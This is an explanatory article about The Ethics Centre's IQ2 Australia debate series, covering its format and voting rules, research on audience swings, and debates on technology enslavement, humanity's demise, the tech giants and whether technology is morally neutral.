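# IQ2 Australia: The Ethics Centre's public debates on technology and artificial intelligence

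## How the debates worked and what the audience votes measure

Intelligence Squared, or IQ2, is a debate series that began in London in 2002. Its founders, the media entrepreneur John Gordon and the magazine editor Jeremy O'Grady, borrowed the format of the Oxford and Cambridge student unions, in which one side proposes a sharply worded motion, the other opposes it, and the audience votes. Independent organisations later ran debates under the name in other countries. The Australian organiser was The Ethics Centre, a Sydney non-profit that advises companies and public bodies on ethics, runs a free counselling helpline and puts on public events. Sources up to 2014 use its older name, St James Ethics Centre.

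The Ethics Centre's *Annual Review 2017–18* counts that year as the tenth of the series, so the debates began in about 2008. Keane's *Is Democracy Not For Everyone?* documents an early one at the Sydney Opera House in October 2009. The debates later spent six years at the City Recital Hall in Sydney before moving to Sydney Town Hall, according to The Ethics Centre's *Annual Report 2016–17*. The Ethics Centre also ran a Melbourne branch at Melbourne Town Hall with the Wheeler Centre, a local literary institution. The branch had apparently lapsed by 2018, when The Ethics Centre wrote that it hoped to take IQ2 to Melbourne the following year. Simon Longstaff, the philosopher who was The Ethics Centre's executive director, chaired the debates in both cities (The Wheeler Centre, 2012), though others sometimes filled in.

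Most of the audience followed the debates remotely. According to Pigs Will Fly (2011), a website that listed the season's motions, the public broadcaster ABC aired every debate on radio and television afterwards. BBC World News showed the 2017 debate on political correctness, and in 2018 the Centre agreed to make all its debates free to watch on SBS On Demand, the streaming service of Australia's other public broadcaster. Ticket sales and a changing list of backers funded the series. The financial company AMP supported it in 2011, the City of Sydney gave $15,345 in 2016–17, and the investment firm Australian Ethical became a sponsor in 2018.

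### An evening, from motion to vote

The organisers first had to settle the motion, and its wording could cause controversy. Honi Soit, the University of Sydney's student newspaper, reported that a public outcry forced the Centre to replace "trans wo/men can never be fe/male" with "society must recognise trans identities". Rewording a motion also matters for the vote, because it can change how many people agree before anyone has spoken.

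The audience voted before the speeches, asked questions after them, and then voted again. Each speaker had eight uninterrupted minutes, according to The Ethics Centre's *IQ2 Debate* (2019), the event page for a debate on ageism. That debate had four speakers, so the speeches took up 32 of the event's 90 minutes. *Published results for the IQ2 debate polling* (Blackford, 2011), a blog post by one of the speakers, describes the speaking order in a 2011 debate on atheism. Longstaff gave an introduction, and then the sides alternated, with the affirmative speaking first and the negative last.

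Sydney Anglicans' *Debate* shows that that 2011 debate had three speakers on each side. Speaking of Research's *Debating Animal Research in Australia* (2016) describes a 2016 debate on animal rights in which three people spoke for the motion. By August 2018 each team had two speakers, and teams were the same size in 2019 and 2022. The date of the change is unclear, and it may not have happened all at once, since Honi Soit names only two speakers on each side of the debate on trans identities.

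From September 2013, visitors to the website iq2oz.com could also discuss the motions and vote on them, according to Silverstripe's *iq2oz.com*. These online votes are much weaker evidence than the hall votes. Croft (2014), a speaker in a debate on foreign investment in farmland, reported that his side had won in the hall and then asked supporters to vote for the motion on the site to "help confirm the majority Australian view". There was nothing improper in that, but a poll to which campaigners can send their supporters mostly measures which side sent more.

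### Two ways to name a winner

Under a final-majority rule, the side with more votes at the end wins, while under a swing rule the win goes to the side whose share grew more between the first and second votes. Both rules have a weakness. The more obvious one is that a team can win under the final-majority rule simply because more of its supporters bought tickets.

In an invented example, 60 people in an audience of 100 support the motion before the debate, 30 oppose it and 10 are undecided. The two teams are equally persuasive, so each converts one in five of the other side's supporters, and the undecided split evenly.

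| Vote before (invented figures) | For afterwards | Against afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| For | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Against | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Undecided | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **Total** | **59** | **41** | **100** |

The affirmative wins by final majority, 59 to 41, but loses badly by swing, because its share fell by one point while the negative's rose by eleven. The affirmative's total barely changed because 12 people left it and 11 others joined. Altogether 28 people changed their vote, which the affirmative's totals alone would not show.

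The teams were equally good by construction, so the swing result comes entirely from the starting numbers. One fifth of 60 is more people than one fifth of 30. In general, if the affirmative starts with *p* per cent, the negative starts with *q*, and each team converts the same fraction *r* of the other's supporters, the affirmative's swing is *r*(*q* − *p*) and the negative's is *r*(*p* − *q*), plus half the undecided for each if they split evenly. The side that started behind therefore wins on swing by 2*r*|*p* − *q*|, and the teams tie only if they start level. In the invented hall, the margin is 2 × 0.2 × 30, or 12 points.

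This happens in real debates. The American series now called Open to Debate uses the swing rule, as its *What Is The Oxford-Style Debate Format?* explains, and since 2012 it has also recorded how individual audience members changed their votes. O'Connell's *Winning a Debate* examines 88 of the series' results and finds six in which the team that lost on swing had converted a larger fraction of both the undecided voters and its opponents' supporters. In a 2018 debate on trigger warnings, the affirmative started with 57 per cent of the vote and the negative with 25. The affirmative won over 44 per cent of the negative's supporters and lost only 26 per cent of its own to the negative. But the affirmative's share fell by one point while the negative's rose by ten, so the negative won.

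O'Connell also found that the negative won six of the seven debates in which the affirmative began with at least 60 per cent of the vote. The sample is small, and O'Connell warns that he chose the cut-off for a related statistical test after looking at the data. He still thinks the swing rule is defensible, since lopsided starts are rare in the American series. Counting conversions as fractions has its own bias, since a side that began with half the audience nearly always won by that measure.

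The Ethics Centre's event pages don't state whether swing or final majority decided the winner, and the surviving results don't settle it. In 2011, Blackford reports, support for "Atheists are wrong" fell by 0.5 points, opposition rose by 10.0, and the motion was "declared lost". That verdict fits the swing rule, but it also fits final majority if the opponents finished in front. Croft wrote that his team won *and* increased its margin, as if these were separate achievements. The Wheeler Centre's *Faith based religious education has no place in public schools* (2014) gives both polls but names no winner. The affirmative rose from 65 to 71 per cent and the negative from 25 to 27, so the affirmative won under either rule, even though a large early lead makes it harder to win on swing.

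The result of the debate on trans identities is harder to call. Honi Soit reports a first vote of 76 per cent for, 4 per cent against and 20 per cent undecided, and an exit poll with 20 per cent against. The negative therefore gained sixteen points, while the affirmative finished on at most 80 per cent, a gain of no more than four. The negative won on swing, but it lost on final majority unless the affirmative fell from 76 per cent to below 20. The newspaper's reviewer regrets the shift but names no winner.

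By 2019 the Centre was presenting the final share of the vote as the result. Its page for "Stop Idolising Youth" says the audience voted against the motion "with 72% of the vote". The page gives no opening vote, so readers can't tell whether the negative gained or lost support during the debate. Other event pages give less information, and The Ethics Centre's *IQ2* (2019), on a debate about immigration, gives no vote at all. The early debates seem to have reported a before-and-after comparison and the later ones a final majority, but no source confirms that the Centre adopted either as a formal rule.

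### Research on the American debates

Researchers have studied persuasion in these debates only with American data, because Intelligence Squared U.S. published full transcripts alongside its votes. In *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates*, Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2016) examined 108 debates from 2006 to 2015 to see whether the way ideas passed between the teams was related to which side won on swing. They identified each side's talking points from the words that distinguished its opening speeches from the other side's. They then looked for words, about ten per debate, that one team introduced during the open discussion and the other team used at least twice.

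Eventual winners took up more of their opponents' new points than losers did, mostly to attack them. In a hand-checked sample of 50 cases, opponents challenged the point in 26 and supported it in 7. A statistical model built on such features predicted the winner correctly 63 to 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Predictions based only on applause and laughter were right 60 per cent of the time, and the number of words each side spoke did not help predict the winner.

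*Winning on the Merits* (Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues, 2017) used 118 debates to try to separate the effect of what speakers argued from how they put it. The model treats each topic within a debate as strong or weak for each side, and infers which from the language around it and the results of other debates. Style alone predicted 66 per cent of winners, and style plus content predicted 74 per cent. Calling a topic strong because it tends to go with winning is somewhat circular, but human raters who did not know the results also judged more of the winners' topics strong, 44 per cent against 30 per cent for the losers. This is decent evidence that content has some influence on who wins, at least with educated audiences and a tightly moderated format, which Wang and colleagues note as a limitation.

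Both papers treat the swing winner as the right answer, so both have the same problem as the invented example. Voting twice only partly separates the effect of the debate from the audience's prior leaning, although Zhang and colleagues argue that it does separate them. In *How to Win at Intelligence Squared US* (2016), the political scientist Lee Drutman found the remaining effect of prior leaning in 119 American debates, where popular positions tended to lose support and unpopular ones to gain it, most strongly on science and technology.

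Audiences also shifted most on technology motions. Counting only people who had taken a side, the median shift towards the winner was 15.3 points on science and technology and 7.6 on politics. Drutman suggests that audiences know less about science and technology and have fewer party cues to follow. A ten-point swing against the favourite in a technology debate is therefore fairly ordinary and can happen without an exceptional speech.

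These are net figures, so more people changed their votes than they show. In PCMA's *How to Use Debate to Boost Audience Engagement*, an organiser of the American series said that 47 per cent of the audience changed its opinion in an average debate. That count leaves out people who voted the same way twice but came to respect the other side. Robert Rosenkranz, the founder of the American series, told Drutman he often met such people. Respect for the other side was also a stated goal of the Australian series, but neither voting rule measures it.

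### Audiences, and the end of the series

The Centre's own reviews show the series growing in the late 2010s, though they mostly give percentages. Audiences rose by 28 per cent in 2016–17, a year of four debates. Attendance broke all previous records the following year, and a further 320,000 people followed the debates through ABC radio and podcasts. The Ethics Centre's *A look back on the highlights of 2018* (2018) adds that live attendance doubled and student numbers tripled. The Ethics Centre's *IQ2 Debate* (2018) reports that more than 900 people attended a debate on fossil fuels at Sydney Town Hall in August 2018. The 2017–18 review lists artificial intelligence and the #MeToo movement among the year's debate subjects.

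The latest known debate took place on 24 March 2022, on the motion "Politicians only care about winning". Access PR's *IQ2 Debate* had announced it as the return of the series, at Sydney Town Hall. The Ethics Centre instead filmed it in a studio and streamed it for $10 a ticket. The Centre's *IQ2 Political Power* (2022) offered people with tickets for the hall a digital ticket and a partial refund. Longstaff hosted, and viewers could still vote. As of November 2026, the Centre's events page lists no upcoming events and does not include IQ2 among its series.

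The Centre has continued to discuss AI in other formats. On 11 September 2025, its resident philosopher, Tim Dean, spoke with Catriona Wallace, a writer and speaker on AI ethics, at the Centre's offices. The event space seats 75, and the conversation was also livestreamed. The Ethics Centre's *The Ethics of AI* (2025) lists the evening's questions, including whether there is anything people shouldn't use AI for and what makes an AI different from a human. The audience could join in but had no motion to vote on.

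## Are we becoming enslaved by our technology? The debate of 2014

On 12 August 2014, six speakers debated the motion "We are becoming enslaved by our technology" at the City Recital Hall in Sydney. Bernard Keane, who covered politics for the online magazine Crikey, spoke for it. His teammates were Alastair MacGibbon, who ran security and internet safety at the IT company Dimension Data, and Katina Michael, an associate professor of information systems at the University of Wollongong. The philosopher Peter Singer spoke against it, alongside the journalist and filmmaker Antony Loewenstein and the self-described information activist Asher Wolf. Simon Longstaff moderated.

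### What "enslaved" could mean

The organisers' description of the motion, quoted in Geek in Sydney's *We are becoming enslaved by our technology*, combined several worries: that people might be losing control of their inventions, that companies and governments might use Big Data to erode personal autonomy, and that people might come to depend on machines so heavily that they lost their humanity. The affirmative speakers also raised addiction. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

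| Sense of "enslaved" | What would have to be true | Who or what holds the power |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | People can't manage without the technology | Possibly nobody |
| Addiction | Users want to stop and can't | The craving, and firms that profit from it |
| Surveillance | Others can use what they learn to steer or punish people | Companies and governments |
| Loss of control | People can no longer direct or stop what they have built | The technology itself |

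A slave, in the ordinary sense, must obey an owner and can't leave. Dependence on technology has at most the second feature. A city depends on its water supply, but nobody calls its residents slaves to it. Surveillance does involve someone with power, but that is a company or a government rather than the technology. Technology itself resembles a master only in the last sense.

Michael performed her speech as a poem and published the text, so her case is easy to check. The fullest published account of the other five speeches is *We Are Becoming Enslaved by Our Technology*, an essay by Jeff Robbins of Rutgers University that first appeared in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine in March 2015. Robbins leaned towards the affirmative and apparently didn't attend the debate. He found most of the negative's arguments "interestingly nuanced", with the possible exception of Singer's, but his account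 of them is still a critic's summary.

### Dependence and the power to refuse

According to Robbins, MacGibbon argued that people increasingly need technology to get through their days and nights, and that this need is taking away their power to choose. The motion follows from this argument if being enslaved means having no choice.

The premise that we increasingly need technology is hard to dispute. The claim that this need takes away our choice is weaker, because people can refuse something they need, even if refusing is hard. Loewenstein argued roughly this, saying that everyone has a choice and nobody has to accept what companies are selling. Wolf agreed with him. MacGibbon answered that most people will take the most convenient path anyway.

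That answer is about what people do, but the dispute was over what they can do. Someone who never refuses technology because refusing is a nuisance is not in the same position as a slave whose owner would punish a refusal. MacGibbon's point is stronger, though, if other people's choice of convenience leaves fewer options for everyone else. For instance, Michael's poem mentions electronic checkouts, and a shopper who dislikes them has less choice once most other shoppers have accepted them.

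A reader's letter shows how the two positions can both be partly right. In *Enslavement by Technology?*, Rachel Eldred (2014) wrote that she had given up social media, the kind of refusal Loewenstein had in mind. She also wrote that she couldn't avoid relying on technology in many other ways, and that the thought of losing her phone had brought her out in a cold sweat. She called this enslavement. Hers is only one person's testimony, but it suggests that giving up a particular service is much easier than giving up the devices people depend on every day.

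### Addiction and consent

Loewenstein's reply works only if users choose freely, and the affirmative used addiction to argue that they often don't. Consent to a product means little if the person couldn't have declined it, and addicts struggle to decline. So if many users are addicts, their apparent choice to keep using technology means little too. Robbins found some of the affirmative's arguments on this point illuminating.

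The argument depends almost entirely on the claim that many users are addicts. In *Enslaved*, Michael (2014) supports this claim with cases of babies who died of dehydration while their parents raised a perfect child online, and of people in their thirties who lose themselves in internet cafés and can't hold a job. She compares the user to a moth flying towards a blue light. She says internet, mobile and gaming addiction are real because "we all know someone who is suffering".

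Cases like these show that some people come to serious harm. But the motion was about "we", so the affirmative also needed to give some idea of how common addiction is. The middle of the poem is closer to ordinary life. The narrator has 17 windows open, frets about an unanswered message to a supervisor and interrupts a tender moment to read an email from the boss. Plenty of listeners probably recognised themselves, but habit explains some of this behaviour just as well as addiction does, and a demanding employer explains some of the rest.

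The negative side's reply was no better supported. According to Robbins, Singer dismissed the question of addictive harm. He asked the audience whether they had consulted their smartphones, appeared surprised by how many hands went up, and told them that they were in the minority. A show of hands measures use, and a person can check a phone out of boredom and then put it away. It would have been more useful to know how many people had tried to cut down and failed.

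### Surveillance

Michael thanks a "Techno-god" for loyalty cards, electronic passports, cameras in every street, apps that are probably tracking her, and laws that make companies keep records of people's communications. She also imagines implants that reveal who people are, where they are going and what condition they are in, a prospect she calls "uberveillance".

The argument that people can always refuse doesn't work well for this list. A shopper can turn down a loyalty card, but a traveller can't refuse an electronic passport and keep travelling, and nobody can opt out of a camera in the street. This was the affirmative's strongest point, because the people being observed often have no say. The negative could still have answered that governments and companies are at fault, and that calling it enslavement *by technology* excuses them.

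In another letter to the magazine, Jonathan Seville Bragdon objected to the argument that the innocent have nothing to hide from surveillance. Whoever holds power can change the rules arbitrarily, he argued, and records that are harmless today may then mark someone as undesirable. If he is right, surveillance reduces people's freedom even while the watchers leave them alone, because their safety depends on the watchers' continued good behaviour. This is closer to the position of a slave with a lenient owner than dependence on technology or addiction to it is.

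### Robots, artificial intelligence and loss of control

Michael mentions AI mainly in lists. She names machine learning between "sensor-rich big data" and "an Internet of Everything". Later she lists artificial intelligence with robots, drones and brain-to-computer interfaces as things that people create because they can. She says people once invented to survive, then to please shareholders, then for convenience, and finally for the sake of inventing.

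Michael imagined a smoke detector that answers questions. She looked up at the ceiling of the hall and asked what to eat for breakfast, which animal is the fastest, and who or what she should believe in. Behind the joke is a fair worry that people who get used to asking a machine for trivial facts may start to take their convictions from it as well. Nothing in the published accounts indicates that the negative side addressed this.

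She asked who would be "at the helm steering" driverless cars, and warned that people would become victims of their own creations. The poem doesn't explain how that would happen. Its closest thing to an argument is a sequence from ENIAC, an early American computer, through mainframes, desktops and laptops to wearable and implantable devices. The sequence shows computers getting smaller and closer to the body, but not taking control from their users, and an implanted pacemaker gives most patients more freedom. An implant that the wearer couldn't remove and somebody else operated would justify the word "enslaved", but in the poem it is speculation.

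Michael concluded that "we're already deeply enslaved", a stronger claim than the motion's, which was that we are becoming so. Her advice is a problem for her case. She told listeners to switch off their devices, go outside and reclaim their lives, but assured them she wasn't asking them to give up email or the washing machine. If they could switch off simply by deciding to, then Loewenstein was right that they had a choice. Her best defence is that people also urge addicts to stop, which assumes that stopping is possible but not that it's easy.

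### What technology does for people

Keane distinguished between what technology does *for* us and what it does *to* us. Robbins liked the distinction and connected it with *The Glass Cage*, Nicholas Carr's book on automation. The distinction is a useful warning against counting only the benefits, but it doesn't prove the motion, because technology can harm people greatly without enslaving them.

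Singer and Loewenstein argued from the benefits of technology, and their main example was the eradication of smallpox. They argued that technology had made people freer by ending a disease that had blighted human life. This is plainly true, and it rebuts the claim that technology in general enslaves people. But "our technology" includes both vaccines and smartphones, and the good that a vaccine did is no evidence about what a phone does to its owner. The example therefore doesn't rebut the narrower claim that digital technology enslaves people, which most of the affirmative's speeches were about.

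Robbins's own objection to the smallpox example was that somemight recreate the virus. That possibility affects how long the benefit will last, not whether there was one. His better point is that technology can liberate and enslave at once. He adds that it is liberating fewer and fewer people, a point he credits to MacGibbon's closing remarks. If so, both teams could have been describing the same technology accurately while thinking of different people.

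Robbins also attributes to Singer the view that it wouldn't matter if machines eventually replaced humans as a species, and calls it "kind of flippant". He paraphrases Singer without quoting him, and he thought the whole speech shallow and underprepared, so his account is weak evidence of what Singer thinks. Singer may have added conditions that Robbins left out. Michael's published text gives the address of the ABC's full recording, which would have the exact words. Even if the paraphrase is fair, the remark doesn't help the negative side much. Replacement, which a later IQ2 motion addressed directly, is different from enslavement, so being untroubled by replacement doesn't show that technology isn't enslaving us.

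### The votes

Robbins reports that after the speeches, 49 per cent of the hall opposed the motion and 46 per cent supported it. The other 5 per cent were presumably undecided. Loewenstein wrote on his website that his side won even though the audience had initially backed the other team. He gives no opening figures, and neither do Robbins and Michael.

His statement is still enough to work out who won on swing. If the affirmative began ahead and ended 3 points behind, the gap moved by more than 3 points towards the negative. Loewenstein had an interest in the result, but Robbins, who regretted it, also describes a swing to the negative. So the negative won under either voting rule. That is weak evidence that it argued better, since swing favours the side that starts behind. Robbins suggested other causes: Singer's prestige, his speaking last, and the comfort of being told that one could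 carry on as before. These are guesses, and a shift of a few people in every hundred would have reversed the result.

The online vote went the other way. Michael recorded 53 per cent for the motion by 10 October 2014, from 766 votes. The printed version of her speech gives the same percentage by 31 October, from 807 votes.

Adding the online votes to the hall votes would be a mistake. The people in the hall had just heard both teams, while an online voter might have watched the whole broadcast or none of it. Some people could have voted in both places. Either side could also send supporters to the website, as Croft did.

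A combined total also can't be calculated, because Robbins gives percentages for the hall but no headcount to weight them by.

Neither group was a representative sample of Australians. The NSW Bar Association's *Get your tickets for IQ2 in 2014* (2013) offered readers of the barristers' newsletter a pass to all five of the season's debates for $125. According to a programme description that Loewenstein reproduces, the audience consisted of "the oldies, some middle aged hipsters and a bunch of law students".

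### The broadcasts and the magazine

The ABC broadcast the debate on Radio National and on the television programme *Big Ideas*. The NSW Bar Association had promised that the season would also air on BBC World, with a potential audience of up to 70 million, but Michael's account of this debate mentions only the ABC.

Most of the published response appeared in *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine*, a quarterly that Michael edited for the engineers' professional body IEEE. The autumn 2014 masthead lists her as editor, and IEEE SSIT, the IEEE society that publishes the magazine, later announced that her second three-year term would end in December 2017. She was therefore editor when the first pieces appeared in December 2014 and when Robbins's essay followed in March 2015.

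The December issue ran her speech as its editorial, followed by readers' letters and a comment by the philosopher Michael Eldred. The magazine's web page for the issue has the debate's question at the top, with lines from her poem underneath. No member of the negative team wrote any of these pieces. The magazine named her as both speaker and editor, but she had published her own side of the debate along with praise for it, so the coverage is a poor guide to how people in general received the debate.

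Her introduction to the editorial also reports only the online vote, which her side was winning. The negative side's win in the hall isn't mentioned until the letters, four pages later. The magazine's website republished the pieces in 2017, and in 2019 IEEE SSIT posted a video of her performance set to pictures from the internet. The later dates don't mean that the debate was attracting new responses.

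Two of the letter writers sided with Michael. Rachel Eldred was surprised by the result and said the poem had given her a "visceral sense" of her own habits. John Holgate suspected from the audience's response to Michael that the negative side's victory was merely rhetorical. This is an odd complaint, since Michael's performance poem itself relied on rhetoric. The American research also found that applause is a poor guide to votes.

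Michael Eldred's *Are We Enslaved by Technology?* (2014) traces the problem to Descartes, who made the individual conscious self the foundation of knowledge. People then imagined the mind as sealed inside the skull and in control of things. In Eldred's view, they have now moved part of that mind into algorithms, which circulate through networks and direct their lives, while people cling to the "delusion" that they can choose. This would defeat Loewenstein's reply, but it also weakens the affirmative case, because technology can't have taken away control that people never had.

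Robbins offered the most concrete picture of how servants might come to dominate their masters. Some ants capture other ants and live off their labour. Robbins cited an experiment in which the biologist Edward O. Wilson removed the slaves from a colony of such ants. The masters took over most of the work but did it badly. They no longer foraged for dead insects and even ignored food in their path. The colony began to starve but recovered when Wilson returned some of the slaves. Wilson compared the evolution of this dependence to a ratchet, because a species can become more dependent but never less. Robbins feared that people who let machines remember, move and pay attention for them would become dependent in the same way.

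The analogy shows that the helpless party can be the one giving the orders, which the word "enslaved" tends to hide. It also has limits, and Wilson rejected any lesson from ants for human slavery. The ratchet works through evolution over many generations, whereas a person who has forgotten how to read a map can learn again. The slaves in the experiment also made their masters dependent but never commanded anyone, and MacGibbon and Loewenstein had been arguing about whether dependence amounts to enslavement.

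## Humanity's demise, lost jobs and the tech giants: the debates of 2017 and 2018

IQ2 returned to technology in three debates at Sydney Town Hall, on the motions that humanity was designing its own demise (October 2017), that it was time to tear down the tech giants (March 2018) and that capitalism was destroying us (October 2018). The Ethics Centre offered recordings of all three, but no transcript, vote or press report has been found for any of them. For the first two, the Centre listed the speakers but did not say which side each was on. The written record is mostly the Centre's publicity, plus a guide to technology ethics that it published in 2018.

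### Humanity's demise

The speakers in 2017 were Clive Hamilton, a professor of public ethics at Charles Sturt University; Kristin Alford, a futurist and director of MOD, a museum at the University of South Australia; Signe Dean, a science journalist; and Toby Walsh, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of New South Wales. The Ethics Centre (2017) introduced the debate by listing troubles including terrorism, water insecurity, refugee crises, climate change and "tech and AI", and asking who was to blame. The Centre counted a debate on artificial intelligence among its subjects for 2017–18, and it was probably this one, since no IQ2 motion is known to have named AI.

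The exact date is doubtful. The Centre gives 28 October 2017, a Saturday, but the 2018 debates on the tech giants, capitalism and fossil fuels were all on Tuesdays. The annual review gives no dates. The event page was written or updated after the debate, since it credits Hamilton with *Silent Invasion*, published in February 2018. A Saturday debate is possible, but "October 2017" is safer. The State Library of NSW's *IQ2 Event Program*, a printed record of topics, dates and places, might settle the question if it covers that season.

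The motion is partly right, since people plainly cause many of the dangers on the Centre's list. But nobody designed climate change, which is a by-product of burning fuel for other reasons. The word "designed" fits AI better, because people build it on purpose even if they don't intend the harm. In *Ethical by Design*, the Centre's guide, Matthew Beard and Simon Longstaff (2018) hold designers responsible for unintended harm too. They ask whether a technology has a just goal, whether it pursues that goal by acceptable means, and whether its makers anticipated its side effects or can respond to them. By that standard, humanity could be to blame for a demise that nobody wanted. But blame doesn't show that a demise is coming, since people can also be to blame for creating a danger that never materialises.

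The Centre's description also moves from the automation of jobs to technology that "may ultimately replace us", which is a different kind of replacement. A worker who loses a job to a machine is still alive and may find other work, whereas machines that replaced humanity would outlive the species. Evidence that machines are taking jobs is very weak evidence that they will replace humanity. Whether it would be bad if they did is a separate question. Singer reportedly thought in 2014 that it wouldn't matter, while Beard and Longstaff start from the premise that human beings deserve care and respect "no matter the cost". They don't try to prove this and accept that some readers will disagree.

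The motion has no deadline, so the likelihood of a demise depends on the period considered. If, for illustration, human inventions had a one in a thousand chance of ending humanity each year, the chance of a demise within *n* years would be 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or about 10 per cent over a century and 63 per cent over a thousand years. Someone thinking about their grandchildren could therefore reject the motion, while someone who agreed on all the facts but was thinking about the distant future could accept it.

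The calculation assumes that the yearly risk stays the same. The Centre's alternative to the motion was that people might be "in the messy process of future-proofing humanity", which would mean that the risk will fall. If it halved every century, the total chance of a demise would never exceed about 18 per cent. So a good debate on this motion needed to cover whether people are getting better at controlling what they make.

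Beard and Longstaff think people can control technology, and reject the belief that it is an unstoppable tide. They take as an example the fear that gene editing will lead to a genetically superior class. If that happens, they argue, it will be through a series of human choices, and people could have chosen differently at each point. They hold that humanity keeps control of its destiny even if it one day loses control of what particular technologies do.

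This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the future is fixed. It doesn't show that a bad outcome is unlikely, because people who could act otherwise often don't. It also treats humanity as if it were a single person making decisions. Beard and Longstaff themselves describe how responsibility gets lost when a company divides a product among small teams, each of which assumes somebody else is looking after the ethics. The same thing can happen among companies and countries.

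They also consider the developer who says that somebody will build the technology anyway, so they may as well do it themselves. They answer that everyone's loved ones will die one day, but this doesn't justify killing them for pay. This defeats the excuse, but the developer's prediction may still be accurate, because the technology will arrive even if most developers refuse to build it and one goes ahead.

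### The charges against the tech giants

The debate on 27 March 2018 featured Amanda Brown, a composer and former violinist with the band the Go-Betweens; John McDuling, who wrote about business and technology for *The Sydney Morning Herald* and *The Age*; Claire Reilly, a senior editor at the technology site CNET; and Alan Jones, an investor in start-ups. The Ethics Centre (2018) named the tech giants as Google, Amazon, Facebook and Apple, and asked whether to tear down the companies and whether to "tear up" their influence. These proposals differ because a government could limit how a company uses its power without breaking it up.

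The Centre wrote that critics accused the tech giants of deliberately making apps addictive, failing to act against bullying, misusing people's data, evading tax and behaving as monopolists. Critics also complained about fake news and Russian interference in American democracy. In the companies' defence, the Centre mentioned the information and convenience they offer and the social good they do.

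A speaker could have proved every charge on the list without showing that tearing the companies down would help. Breaking up a company directly addresses monopoly but is a poor answer to addictive design, because several smaller apps would still profit from their users' attention and might compete harder for it. It could also leave the same personal data in the hands of more firms. A government that wants more tax from a large company can change the tax law. The charge on the Centre's event page is "tax evasion", which is a crime, but Beard and Longstaff write of tax avoidance, which is usually legal, and class it with underpaying staff as a problem of business ethics in general.

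The defence has a similar gap. Even if people find online search useful, that is a reason to keep Google at its present size only if its size makes the service better. Size may improve social networks, which people join because their friends are already there, but it's less obvious that it improves an online shop.

On addiction, the Centre's page says that apps change users' "neural pathways", which is less alarming than it sounds because learning to play the violin changes the brain too. Beard and Longstaff offer a better account in their discussion of nudges, which are design choices meant to influence what people decide. One example is a video service that lines up the next video as soon as the last one ends. The viewer can still leave, but now has to act to stop watching rather than to continue. Beard and Longstaff don't condemn nudging outright, because every design frames choices in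 some way. They would judge each nudge by its purpose, its effects and who benefits from it, so a fitness app's reminder to go for a walk comes out better than a feature that keeps people watching for the company's sake.

They also discuss two uses of people's data and behaviour. In a study published in 2014, researchers used Facebook's algorithm to control whether users saw positive or negative posts, and found that this could influence their moods. Beard and Longstaff object that the researchers didn't screen for people with mental health problems or debrief anyone afterwards. They also speculate that the effects could have included suicide. The missing safeguards were a fault whether or not anyone was harmed.

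The other case is reCaptcha, Google's test for telling people apart from software. Users copied out hard-to-read words or picked out images, and most didn't know their answers were training AI. The harm to any one person was tiny, but Beard and Longstaff object that Google may have used people as parts of a machine without telling them. They suggest it could have informed users and let them opt out.

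### Can technology be morally neutral?

The Centre also asked a broader question, "Is morally neutral technology possible?" The answer affects who is to blame in several of the charges. If a social network is just a tool, only the bullies are at fault for bullying, but if its design makes bullying easier or more rewarding, its owners share the fault. The question hardly matters for the charges about monopoly and tax, which concern how a company behaves, whatever it sells.

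Stephanie Hare's book *Technology Is Not Neutral* presents the disagreement as a contest between two imaginary teams. The team for neutrality argues that technology is neither good nor bad and that everything depends on how people use it. Hare attributes this view to Daniela Rus, a prominent computer scientist.

Beard and Longstaff call neutrality a myth. Their guide is the Centre's fullest answer to its own question, though the speakers in March couldn't have read the finished version, which cites a newspaper article published three days after the debate. They start with the slogan that guns don't kill people, people do. They argue that someone holding a gun sees the world as a series of potential targets and has a new way of acting on it. They add that the person now has only two options, shooting or not shooting, but this is an overstatement because "not shooting" covers everything else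 a person might do. They need only the weaker claim that a gun makes killing easier, so some killings happen that otherwise wouldn't.

Beard and Longstaff next argue that making something involves a judgement about what is good. Making a gun implies that killing is sometimes acceptable, and the inventors of the car took freedom of movement to be good. A defender of neutrality can agree that inventors have values and still deny that their inventions do. The guide's own example of the Gatling gun supports this reply. Beard and Longstaff say that the gun, once the deadliest weapon in the world, was meant to reduce casualties. They use it to illustrate a habit of expecting the right invention to fix any problem, but it also shows that an invention's effects can be the opposite of what its maker valued.

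The guide is more convincing when it discusses particular features. It borrows from the researchers Jenny Davis and James Chouinard, who say an object can request, demand, encourage, discourage, refuse or allow an action by its user. A cash machine demands a PIN, for instance, and a mailing list with its unsubscribe link in tiny print discourages people from leaving.

This makes part of the dispute testable. A company could randomly give half its subscribers a large unsubscribe link and the other half a small one. If fewer people left in the second group, the design would be the cause, because the two groups would otherwise be alike. But the sixth category, allowing an action, complicates Beard and Longstaff's argument. They say that allowing is "neutral with regard to action", and give the example of a car that can travel at many speeds. So a feature can be neutral with respect to a particular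 choice, even if no technology is entirely free of values.

The guide's best example against the claim that technology is neutral is COMPAS, a program some American courts have used to estimate how likely offenders are to commit another crime. According to Beard and Longstaff, it was right about 60 per cent of the time for both black and white people, but it tended to overestimate the risk from black offenders and underestimate the risk from white ones. They say that equal accuracy and equal kinds of error are mathematically incompatible. This is a little loose, but the two do conflict if "accuracy" means that a high-risk label is right equally often in both groups.

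| Invented figures | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People assessed | 100 | 100 |
| Reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Labelled high risk | 50 | 20 |
| Labelled high risk and reoffend | 40 | 16 |
| Labelled high risk but don't reoffend | 10 | 4 |

A high-risk label is right 80 per cent of the time in both groups, and the program catches 80 per cent of the reoffenders in both. But it wrongly labels 10 of the 50 people in group A who don't reoffend (20 per cent), and only 4 of the 80 in group B (5 per cent). The difference comes from the groups' different rates of reoffending. The designers could equalise the false alarm rates, but then the label would be less reliable for one group than for the other, or the program would miss more of one group's reoffenders. Even if they call the program a mere tool, they have to decide which kind of unfairness is worse, and the program will apply their decision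 to everyone it assesses.

Beard and Longstaff still don't blame the technology. A machine can cause harm, they write, but moral responsibility requires being able to choose one's actions and to have acted otherwise. They would hold a machine morally responsible only if it had human-level intelligence, conscience, mortality and the other human characteristics. Mortality is a strange condition, since a person who could live forever would presumably still be responsible for a murder. Even without that condition, their argument would place the blame on people for now.

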